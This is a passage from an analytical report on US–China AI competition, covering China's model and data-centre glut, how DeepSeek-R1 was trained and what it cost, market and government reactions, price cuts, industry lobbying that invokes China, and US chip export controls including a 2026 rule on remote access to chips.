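The Chinese term for such increasingly fierce competition over shrinking returns is *neijuan*, or involution. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the Hundred Model War "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". He had an interest in fewer competitors, but the unused capacity in China's data centres supports his claim. Developers and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. A national plan was supposed to send heavy computing work to western provinces with cheaper electricity, but many of the projects were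 elsewhere. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and investors have abandoned more than 100 projects.

The state contributed more to this waste than to the glut of models. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official digitalisation targets, often without regard to demand. She adds that scattered small centres compete for a limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently than large cloud companies do. The local rush to build may therefore have slowed China's leading developers by tying up chips they could have used.

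Companies in the Hundred Model War reacted to their competitors, which is the most important test of whether they behaved commercially. They copied an American product, then cut prices because a domestic competitor had done so. State money did not replace this competition and probably helped more companies enter the market and survive. The central government has since begun a campaign against "involution", or excessive competition, but it has had little effect so far.

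### Electric vehicles and solar panels

China's electric-vehicle industry has already been through this cycle. About 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained production licences. The government began to withdraw the subsidies in 2020, and roughly 400 of the companies closed. Investors lost heavily, but a price war left the survivors with very low costs. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million, and exported more than a million vehicles for the first time. The shake-out continues, and analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 Chinese electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

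Solar manufacturers outgrew domestic demand even further. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar writing in the DigiChina collection, reports that they can make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, more than the 950 or so gigawatts of solar capacity China added over five years. In the latest year he gives, China added 315 gigawatts. The manufacturers have to sell the surplus abroad or leave capacity idle.

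Wang thinks AI is starting to follow the same course, which wastes investors' money but produces world-leading exporters for the state. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. The next month, Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with about 41 per cent of the total.

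These figures measure popularity more than export earnings, since anyone can download an open model without paying its developer. AI also differs from cars in ways that could weaken the precedent. A carmaker that survives a price war keeps its factories and suppliers, whereas a model can lose most of its commercial value within a year. Carmakers could also expand as long as they could buy steel and batteries, but Chinese model developers depend on advanced chips whose export the United States restricts. A developer may survive the price war with low costs and still fall behind on capability.

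The precedent also bears on whether foreigners could restrain Chinese developers. Wang thinks American limits on investment will make little difference because Chinese companies are not short of capital, and suggests that other countries restrict Chinese companies' access to their markets instead. Such restrictions would first affect who sells the technology, and might prevent the rise of another BYD. They would slow the development of AI only if developers needed foreign customers to fund their research, and DeepSeek has shown that a leading developer can raise more than 150 billion yuan at home in a single year.

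### What the state is racing towards

Chinese planners' clearest AI targets are for adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, the government aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The section on improving the underlying models has no comparable numerical target.

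The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in 2026, has the same emphasis. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in the DigiChina collection that the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. On AGI, it only encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and the government's annual work report does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, who edited the collection with Graham Webster, concludes that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile subject for researchers but does not want companies to pursue it above all else.

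Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He argues that Chinese leaders treat frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy. He traces the pursuit of general AI to a research goal in the 2017 national plan. Beijing's city government, with support from the science ministry, backed a new institute for general AI in 2020. Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

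Some of this evidence depends on Johnson's translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", as Costigan notes, and ordinary language models already have many purposes. A city programme with the term in its title therefore does not necessarily aim at human-level intelligence, although the Beijing institute does seek agents with human core cognitive abilities. Johnson also overstates the case when he argues that AI Plus in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, because China could reach 90 per cent adoption with agents far short of AGI.

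Chinese officials' private actions are better evidence of their frontier ambitions than the words they use. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* reports that in the spring of 2024 ten government agencies called one leading Chinese AI company in a single month, all urging action on home-grown models. Many Chinese firms were then building on Meta's free model, Llama, which would have been good enough if officials had cared only about adoption. Their motive was partly geopolitical, since they feared that the United States could use a lead in AI to hold China back. The report of the calls comes from one unnamed company, but regulators also simplified approvals that year, and more than a dozen local governments began to offer researchers subsidised compute.

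National capability in this sense can fall short of AGI. A government that fears losing access to American technology needs domestic models good enough to replace it and domestic chips to run them on, and much of the state's support goes toward these. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay half as much for power. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, explains in the DigiChina collection that compatibility with domestic hardware had in practice become a requirement for large public contracts. This gave Zhipu a commercial reason to adapt its models without a state order.

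DeepSeek produced the breakthrough that officials wanted with little state funding, relying mainly on money from Liang's hedge fund until 2026. In May of that year, Liang repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). DeepSeek offered both a cheap Chinese model that factories and ministries could adopt and a chance at AGI, and the national AI fund's managers may have bought into the company for either reason or both.

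## Responses to DeepSeek-R1 in the United States and China, 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone could download it for free, and it came close to OpenAI's best available model in mathematics and programming. R1 startled investors and officials in both countries at about the same time, so the order in which they reacted is a rough natural test of whether race pressure comes mainly from markets or from governments.

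### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a language model it had published the month before. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This saves a great deal of compute.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, an automated form of trial and error. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they gave the model questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. A longer version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that the model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward r for a correct answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The researchers then scored each attempt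 against the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0 (ignoring the reward for format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an A of about 1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes reasoning with a positive A more likely and reasoning with a negative A less likely. Other developers commonly train a second model to help judge the attempts, but DeepSeek avoided that expense by comparing the attempts with one another.

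The researchers supplied no worked solutions at this stage, yet the model's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the researchers first tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 samples, most of them correct solutions that the improved model had written, and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

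The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. R1 did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions and on one of two tests of practical software engineering. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China.

Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected DeepSeek of distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though V3 had learned from web pages that contain some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, cannot be certain of this, but he thinks other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggest that DeepSeek's method is good enough without copying, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed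 in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek was less thorough about safety. Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, about equal to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as superior only with the filtering system that DeepSeek runs on its own service. People who downloaded R1 did not get that system. DeepSeek also added detail about safety in response to reviewers at the journal, which published the paper eight months after R1's release. The lack of thoroughness might reflect haste, but a small company could have neglected safety reports without fearing that competitors would overtake it.

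### What it cost, and who paid

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, with the reviewed paper. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $294,000. That figure leaves out V3, which took another 2.788 million hours. The two together cost

(2,788,000 + 147,000) × $2 ≈ $5.9 million.

Even this figure covers little more than the final training runs. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments from V3's total, and a company that buys its chips must pay for them upfront. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

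Chip hours allow a better comparison than dollars. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip hours on superior chips and performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3 or worse. V3 took about an eleventh as many hours by DeepSeek's own count, which some people doubt.

DeepSeek's money came from the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded the fund in 2015 and DeepSeek in 2023, according to Newsday. Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence* reports that he owned 84 per cent of DeepSeek, that people connected with the fund owned the rest, and that the government had not invested. GZERO Media reports that Tencent and Alibaba both tried to buy stakes, but Liang was reluctant to accept conditions that might stop him from giving the models away.

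"Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said, blaming American bans on advanced chip shipments instead. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 chips, which Nvidia says it delivered before the United States stopped their sale to China. Before R1, the American government may have affected DeepSeek's work more than any other government did.

### What each explanation predicts

Prices, release dates and product plans should change first if commercial pressure dominates, and budgets, controls and official statements should change first if geopolitical pressure does. Companies can move faster than governments under either kind of pressure, so it also helps to ask whether each party would have reacted the same way if an American start-up had released R1. An investor in chipmakers would fear a model that needs fewer chips wherever it came from, but a president would be much less likely to treat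 an American model as a warning to the country.

The table starts in December 2024 because some of the apparent responses to R1 were already under way by then.

| Date | Companies and investors | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its training cost. OpenAI previews o3-mini, a small reasoning model | |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman announces that o3-mini is ready and will launch in a couple of weeks | |
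| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump revokes President Biden's order on AI |
| 25–26 January | DeepSeek's chatbot becomes the top free app in Apple's store | |
| 27–28 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 per cent. Altman promises to bring some releases forward | Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake up call" |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, including to free users | |
| February | | Vice President JD Vance speaks in Paris. Xi Jinping meets Liang and other executives |

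### OpenAI's reply

On the evening of 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. He also wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Altman had customers and investors to reassure, so the post is weak evidence of OpenAI's release schedule, but in it he treated DeepSeek as a commercial rival.

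Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1. But Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* reported on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that the model was finished and that OpenAI planned to launch it by the end of the month. OpenAI released it two weeks after that report, so R1 might have brought the release forward by a few days at most.

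The terms on which OpenAI released o3-mini are better evidence of a response. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) reports that free users of ChatGPT could try a reasoning model for the first time. Subscribers to two paid plans could send 150 messages a day, up from 50 with the previous small model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. A company can change limits like these in days, and DeepSeek was giving its reasoning model away. OpenAI also charged developers 93 per cent less per token than for o1, according to McKay's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI*. The lower price is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had designed o3-mini to be cheap before R1 was released.

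### Why the market fell, and what it did to spending

Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value on 27 January, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell more than 19 per cent, and shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC fell more than 15 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Energy companies' shares fell too (Channels TV, 2025). Investors presumably sold because they expected AI developers to need fewer chips and less power.

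V3's low cost had been public for a month by then, so it alone did not cause the fall. In the meantime, DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI's best model, and its app had become popular with the public. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means the estimated American lead, Δ, shrank while enmity stayed the same. Chris McGuire, who helped design the American chip controls, later put the lead at "months but not years" in an interview with The Wall Street Journal.

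Investors kept spending after the fall. Private American investors put $104 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2025, though they had probably agreed some of those deals before the shock. If investors had gone on believing that AI needed fewer chips, they might have financed fewer data centres, which would have slowed the race. LatestLY quotes Altman as saying in response to R1 that "more compute is more important". He had an obvious interest in that view, but it is reasonable. DeepSeek had published its method, so American labs could use it too, and with more chips they could train larger models or train for longer.

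DeepSeek-R1 did not cause Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build American data centres, though it did test whether the plan would survive bad news. Fortune called Stargate "newly announced" on 28 January, eight days after R1's release, and a project of that size takes longer than eight days to arrange.

### Washington

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, the day DeepSeek released R1. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, but it gave officials no power to block a release, so revoking it reduced the government's information more than it loosened limits on developers. The White House must have planned the repeal before it knew about R1.

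David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, later used R1 to defend the decision. He argued that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War", an argument he had been making for years. R1 was convenient for both men, much as Beijing's 2017 plan had been for Musk when OpenAI was already considering a new structure.

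Vance said in Paris in February that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". His motive was geopolitical and he rejected restraint outright, but Trump had already set that direction by repealing Biden's executive order on AI.

The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports that some American agencies have also banned DeepSeek's models from government devices, citing security. Italy, Australia and Taiwan imposed bans too. These bans were imposed because DeepSeek is Chinese, and would not have followed an American release. DeepSeek loses some users as a result, but the bans do not slow its research or anyone else's. The American limits on chip sales to China dated from 2022 and 2023, so they were not a response to R1.

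### Beijing

China's premier, Li Qiang, told officials that the country "finally has a model it can be proud of", according to The Wall Street Journal. About a month after the release, Xi called Liang and other technology executives to a meeting and told them to concentrate on AI, which he thought could determine how well China competes. The newspaper's accounts of both occasions, including the wording, came from people familiar with them.

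Chinese government support for AI increased after R1. Under a "whole of society" campaign, China is building computing clusters in places such as Inner Mongolia, where wind and solar power are cheap. It aims to link hundreds of data centres into one shared pool by 2028. It is also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the power grid. But the state had been pressing companies for home-grown models since the spring of 2024, and local governments had begun to subsidise compute before R1. The campaign therefore expanded an existing effort, and it is impossible to say how much of the increase is due to R1.

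R1 changed which company Chinese leaders looked to. A company chose the product, customers took it up, and political leaders then adopted it as a national success. In Japan's Fifth Generation project, by contrast, a ministry chose the machine and then failed to interest companies in it. The Chinese leaders' motive was geopolitical, since Xi spoke of China's position and Li of its pride. Liang's motives are less clear, but he was pursuing AGI before the meeting and had refused outside money, so there is little sign that the state had directed his work.

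Tencent and Alibaba had commercial motives when they tried to buy shares in DeepSeek, a competitor they had failed to match. It is harder to tell whether Alibaba's three-year spending plan for cloud and AI hardware was a response to R1. The plan coincided with the excitement over the model, but a company of that size would have needed more than a few weeks to prepare it. Chinese price cuts are even weaker evidence of a response to R1, because DeepSeek's earlier models had already started a price war in China.

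### What the dates cannot settle

The American political reaction to DeepSeek-R1 cannot be fully separated from the inauguration of a new president, which coincided with the model's release. New administrations announce many policies in their first weeks, and this one would have favoured faster AI development whatever DeepSeek did.

A budget takes months, but a president can issue an order in a day, as Trump did on 20 January. The slow pace of government therefore only partly explains why his administration's reaction to R1 was mainly verbal in the weeks that followed. During those weeks, OpenAI changed what it offered to hundreds of millions of people. This difference favours the commercial explanation of race pressure in the United States. In China, the state reacted more substantially, but only after a private company had already succeeded.

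A timeline will always show more of what companies sell than of what governments ask them to do, because pressure that governments apply in private leaves no public date. The ten agencies that called one Chinese company in 2024 did not announce the calls, and American officials can call companies too.

No developer is known to have delayed a model in these weeks because of R1, and nobody could have withdrawn R1. Hugging Face users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, and a government order to shut down a company's service would not recall copies that people in other countries already had.

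### Chinese prices and American price cuts in 2026

By 2026, pressure from China on American labs was most visible in the labs' prices. At the end of July, OpenAI announced that it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. In August, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent instead of raising it as planned. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

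Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told The Business Times that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of his daily work. Consider a customer with the same needs who buys 100 million output tokens a month and has been using only Sonnet 5, at a cost of $1,000. If this customer moves 70 per cent of the work to GLM-5.2, the new bill is

30 × $10 + 70 × $4.40 = $608.

The customer saves 39 per cent, but Anthropic loses 70 per cent of its revenue from that customer. Li's costs would be different because he ran the model on his own server. Matching the Chinese price would also hurt revenue. After an 80 per cent price cut, OpenAI must sell five times as many tokens to earn the same amount.

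The newspaper attributes the price changes to Chinese competition, which was probably one cause of the cuts, and a stronger one for routine work than for the hardest tasks. The timing fits, and eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter over a month that summer were Chinese. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and Anthropic dropped its price increase only after OpenAI cut prices. American models still earned the most in most of the market, and Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 types of task. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes several separate markets and thinks American companies lack a good product for customers who want a cheap model they can control.

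Lower prices could slow the race by leaving labs less to spend on compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reports that officials in Washington worry about this because cheap Chinese models make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their investments. But lower prices could also speed up the race. If a cheap model can do most of what last year's best model did, a lab can charge high prices only for something better, which gives it a reason to release its next model sooner.

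Distillation would shorten that period of high prices further. Lin William Cong of Nanyang Technological University points out that competitors can train their own models on a language model's output. A lab that pays for a breakthrough may then have only a few months to earn the money back.

The American government has begun to treat this commercial problem as a geopolitical one. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to investigate whether Chinese open models relied on stolen intellectual property, and raised the possibility of sanctions. The government also promotes exports of American chips, models and data centres as a package, and presses its allies to choose between American and Chinese AI. Meta and Nvidia have released open models of their own. The Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to its country's most advanced models, which would relieve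 some of the price pressure on American labs. These steps affect who sells AI and to whom, but do not require developers to slow down.

Cheap downloadable models also make it harder for any one country to hold back. Chan reports a second worry in Washington, that Chinese models of comparable ability could let users get around American rules on AI. If the United States delayed a domestic model for safety testing, customers could switch to a Chinese one. That objection applies only to models no better than the ones people can already download. Delaying a much more capable model would still keep its abilities from the public until someone else caught up, though R1 shows that this may take only months.

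## The China argument in US lobbying, and export controls as a test of it

American technology companies were warning Washington about Chinese competition long before DeepSeek released R1. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate in 2018 after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on Facebook's users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that American firms would fall behind them if Congress restricted work on facial recognition. According to Transformer, which has compiled many such statements, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square two years earlier to court the Chinese government. Between the jog and the testimony, China had announced its plan to lead in AI, but Congress had also begun to consider regulating his company.

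In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI should get billions of dollars of public money because it had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official came to regard the warning as just "a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

### From testimony to campaign funds

In 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047 also used the China argument. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them, so the China argument may not have decided the outcome.

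In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its supporters also warned of losing to China. The ban never became law, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

That March, OpenAI used the argument more broadly when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. The company asked for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted material, all of which it would have wanted even if China had no AI industry. The administration's plan, published in July under the title "Winning the Race", called for faster construction and more government purchases, and discouraged state regulation. The overlap is only weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the administration already favoured deregulation.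 Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) observes that any seriously ambitious American policy now insists on security against China.

Companies then used the argument in elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs to influence state politics and also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose head argues that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

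The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that American AI companies gain the patronage of their own government, and perhaps of others, when economic and security goals are treated as one. A company could therefore profit from talk of a race with China even if it feared only American competitors.

### The argument that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He disputes the belief that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that the winner will dominate the world permanently. A Lowy Institute commentary traces the term for such dominance, "decisive strategic advantage", to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The belief assumes, among other things, that AI will speed up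 AI research and that a large enough lead will become permanent. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a permanent lead may eventually become possible.

He objects that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that American-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of China's race to superintelligence. In his view, the real race is among companies, most of them American. Beijing's targets mostly concern adoption, which gives him some support. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. The paper also notes that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

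Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If American officials cut safety rules or restrict exports to win, Chinese leaders may decide they have to compete, and their response will seem to confirm the original fear. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example of this at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The Action Plan had just come out, and its first line describes a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant told her group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

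Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two are not independent sources. His argument is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. A government can compete for exports and military power without believing in superintelligence, and he expects some officials to want a lead in AI as they would in any strategically important technology. He doubts that there is a winner-takes-all competition, the kind that would justify the greatest risks.

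### What officials believed

China was a serious competitor, even though companies had reason to exaggerate the threat. Its government itself set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, in a plan the State Council published in 2017. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which opposes sacrificing regulation to speed, accepts that AI creates real security problems. It also cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The speed of that change suggests that any lead America gained by dropping its safeguards would not last long.

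American officials also held the belief privately, as President Biden's senior advisers showed in background talks with journalists. They had already acted on it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when they restricted chip sales at an American company's expense.

Industry may have shaped what the officials believed. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a national commission on AI that was full of industry insiders and called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several officials who worked on the 2022 controls had links to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million and has close ties to Anthropic. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder. But one of these officials, Jason Matheny, had studied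 existential risk at Oxford, which suggests he acted more from conviction than to promote industry's interests. The policy also hurt Nvidia, which sold the chips, so it was not simply what industry wanted.

Biden's advisers wanted to deny China the chips because they feared that it might reach AGI first. President Trump's officials saw the race differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. An official who doesn't expect AGI soon and measures success by market share can see selling chips to China as a way to win.

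### Why chip exports are the harder test

A company loses nothing by citing China to oppose a regulation it already dislikes. US restrictions on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales, so Nvidia's choices about them are better evidence of its motives than OpenAI's submission is of OpenAI's motives.

Nvidia lobbied to be allowed to sell chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company raised its annual lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists from 4 to 34. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, also sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. A former official of the association told CBS that Nvidia would not even let the group write "we recognize your national security concerns". Nvidia replied that Teter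 is forthright and respectful.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing alternatives and keeps it dependent on the United States. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang largely persuaded Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants tighter export controls, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Both men appeal to the national interest in support of policies that suit their companies.

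### From the first controls to the H200

Since October 2022 American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains. In 2023 the government stopped Chinese companies from ordering the chips through overseas affiliates. Biden's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited chip exports to much of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. That decision suited both chip sellers and officials who wanted to spread American technology, so it does not show whether profit or policy mattered more.

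Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within Biden's limits. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China and then let them resume, which angered national security experts. Later that year it announced it would also loosen controls on the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff. The tariff is hard to explain as a security measure, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese lab.

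Officials then had to write the conditions for H200 sales. They wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. On a call in January 2026, Teter told more than a dozen of these officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and that "he wants this to go fast". Nvidia called the rule on cloud customers a deal-killer and tried to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. This account comes from *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of Semafor's reporting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, called such discussions with companies routine.

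Lutnick stalled action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China even after Trump agreed to it in May, August and November 2026, according to Caputo and Curi's six unnamed sources. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the officials who wanted action, and Elon Musk supported them when Trump called him. Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war. His department denied that Bessent had confronted him.

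Lutnick had grounds for his warning apart from any wish to help Nvidia. Beijing had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and the administration had responded by delaying or dropping measures that might antagonise China. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks* cites Wall Street Journal reporting on this truce. Nvidia's lobbying and China's leverage pushed in the same direction, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

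In July 2026, some members of Congress tried to take the decision on chip exports to China away from the administration by adding the AI OVERWATCH Act, which limits those exports, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

### The rule on overseas data centres

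The export controls had always left a large gap. A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no chip, software or technology.

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that by August 2026 officials were drafting a rule to close this gap. In November a scandal at Nvidia gave them an opportunity to act. Nvidia's Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation over possible export violations. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of being a Chinese agent, a claim that NPR has not verified. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.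 Nvidia's Huang resigned but soon returned to his post.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule within days of his resignation. Its unusual statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of the split between agencies. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

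The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes face the same limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together towards the threshold, and the rule can also apply to chips that an operator has already installed. Sellers now also need a licence to send most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

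The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million hours on the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. On 750 chips, the same training run would last

2,788,000 / 750 ≈ 3,717 hours,

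or about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power, without a licence, to train a model like DeepSeek's best of 2024. It will struggle to train a much larger one quickly.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control rented computing. A company that sues could cite this earlier position against the bureau.

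### What the controls did to Chinese developers

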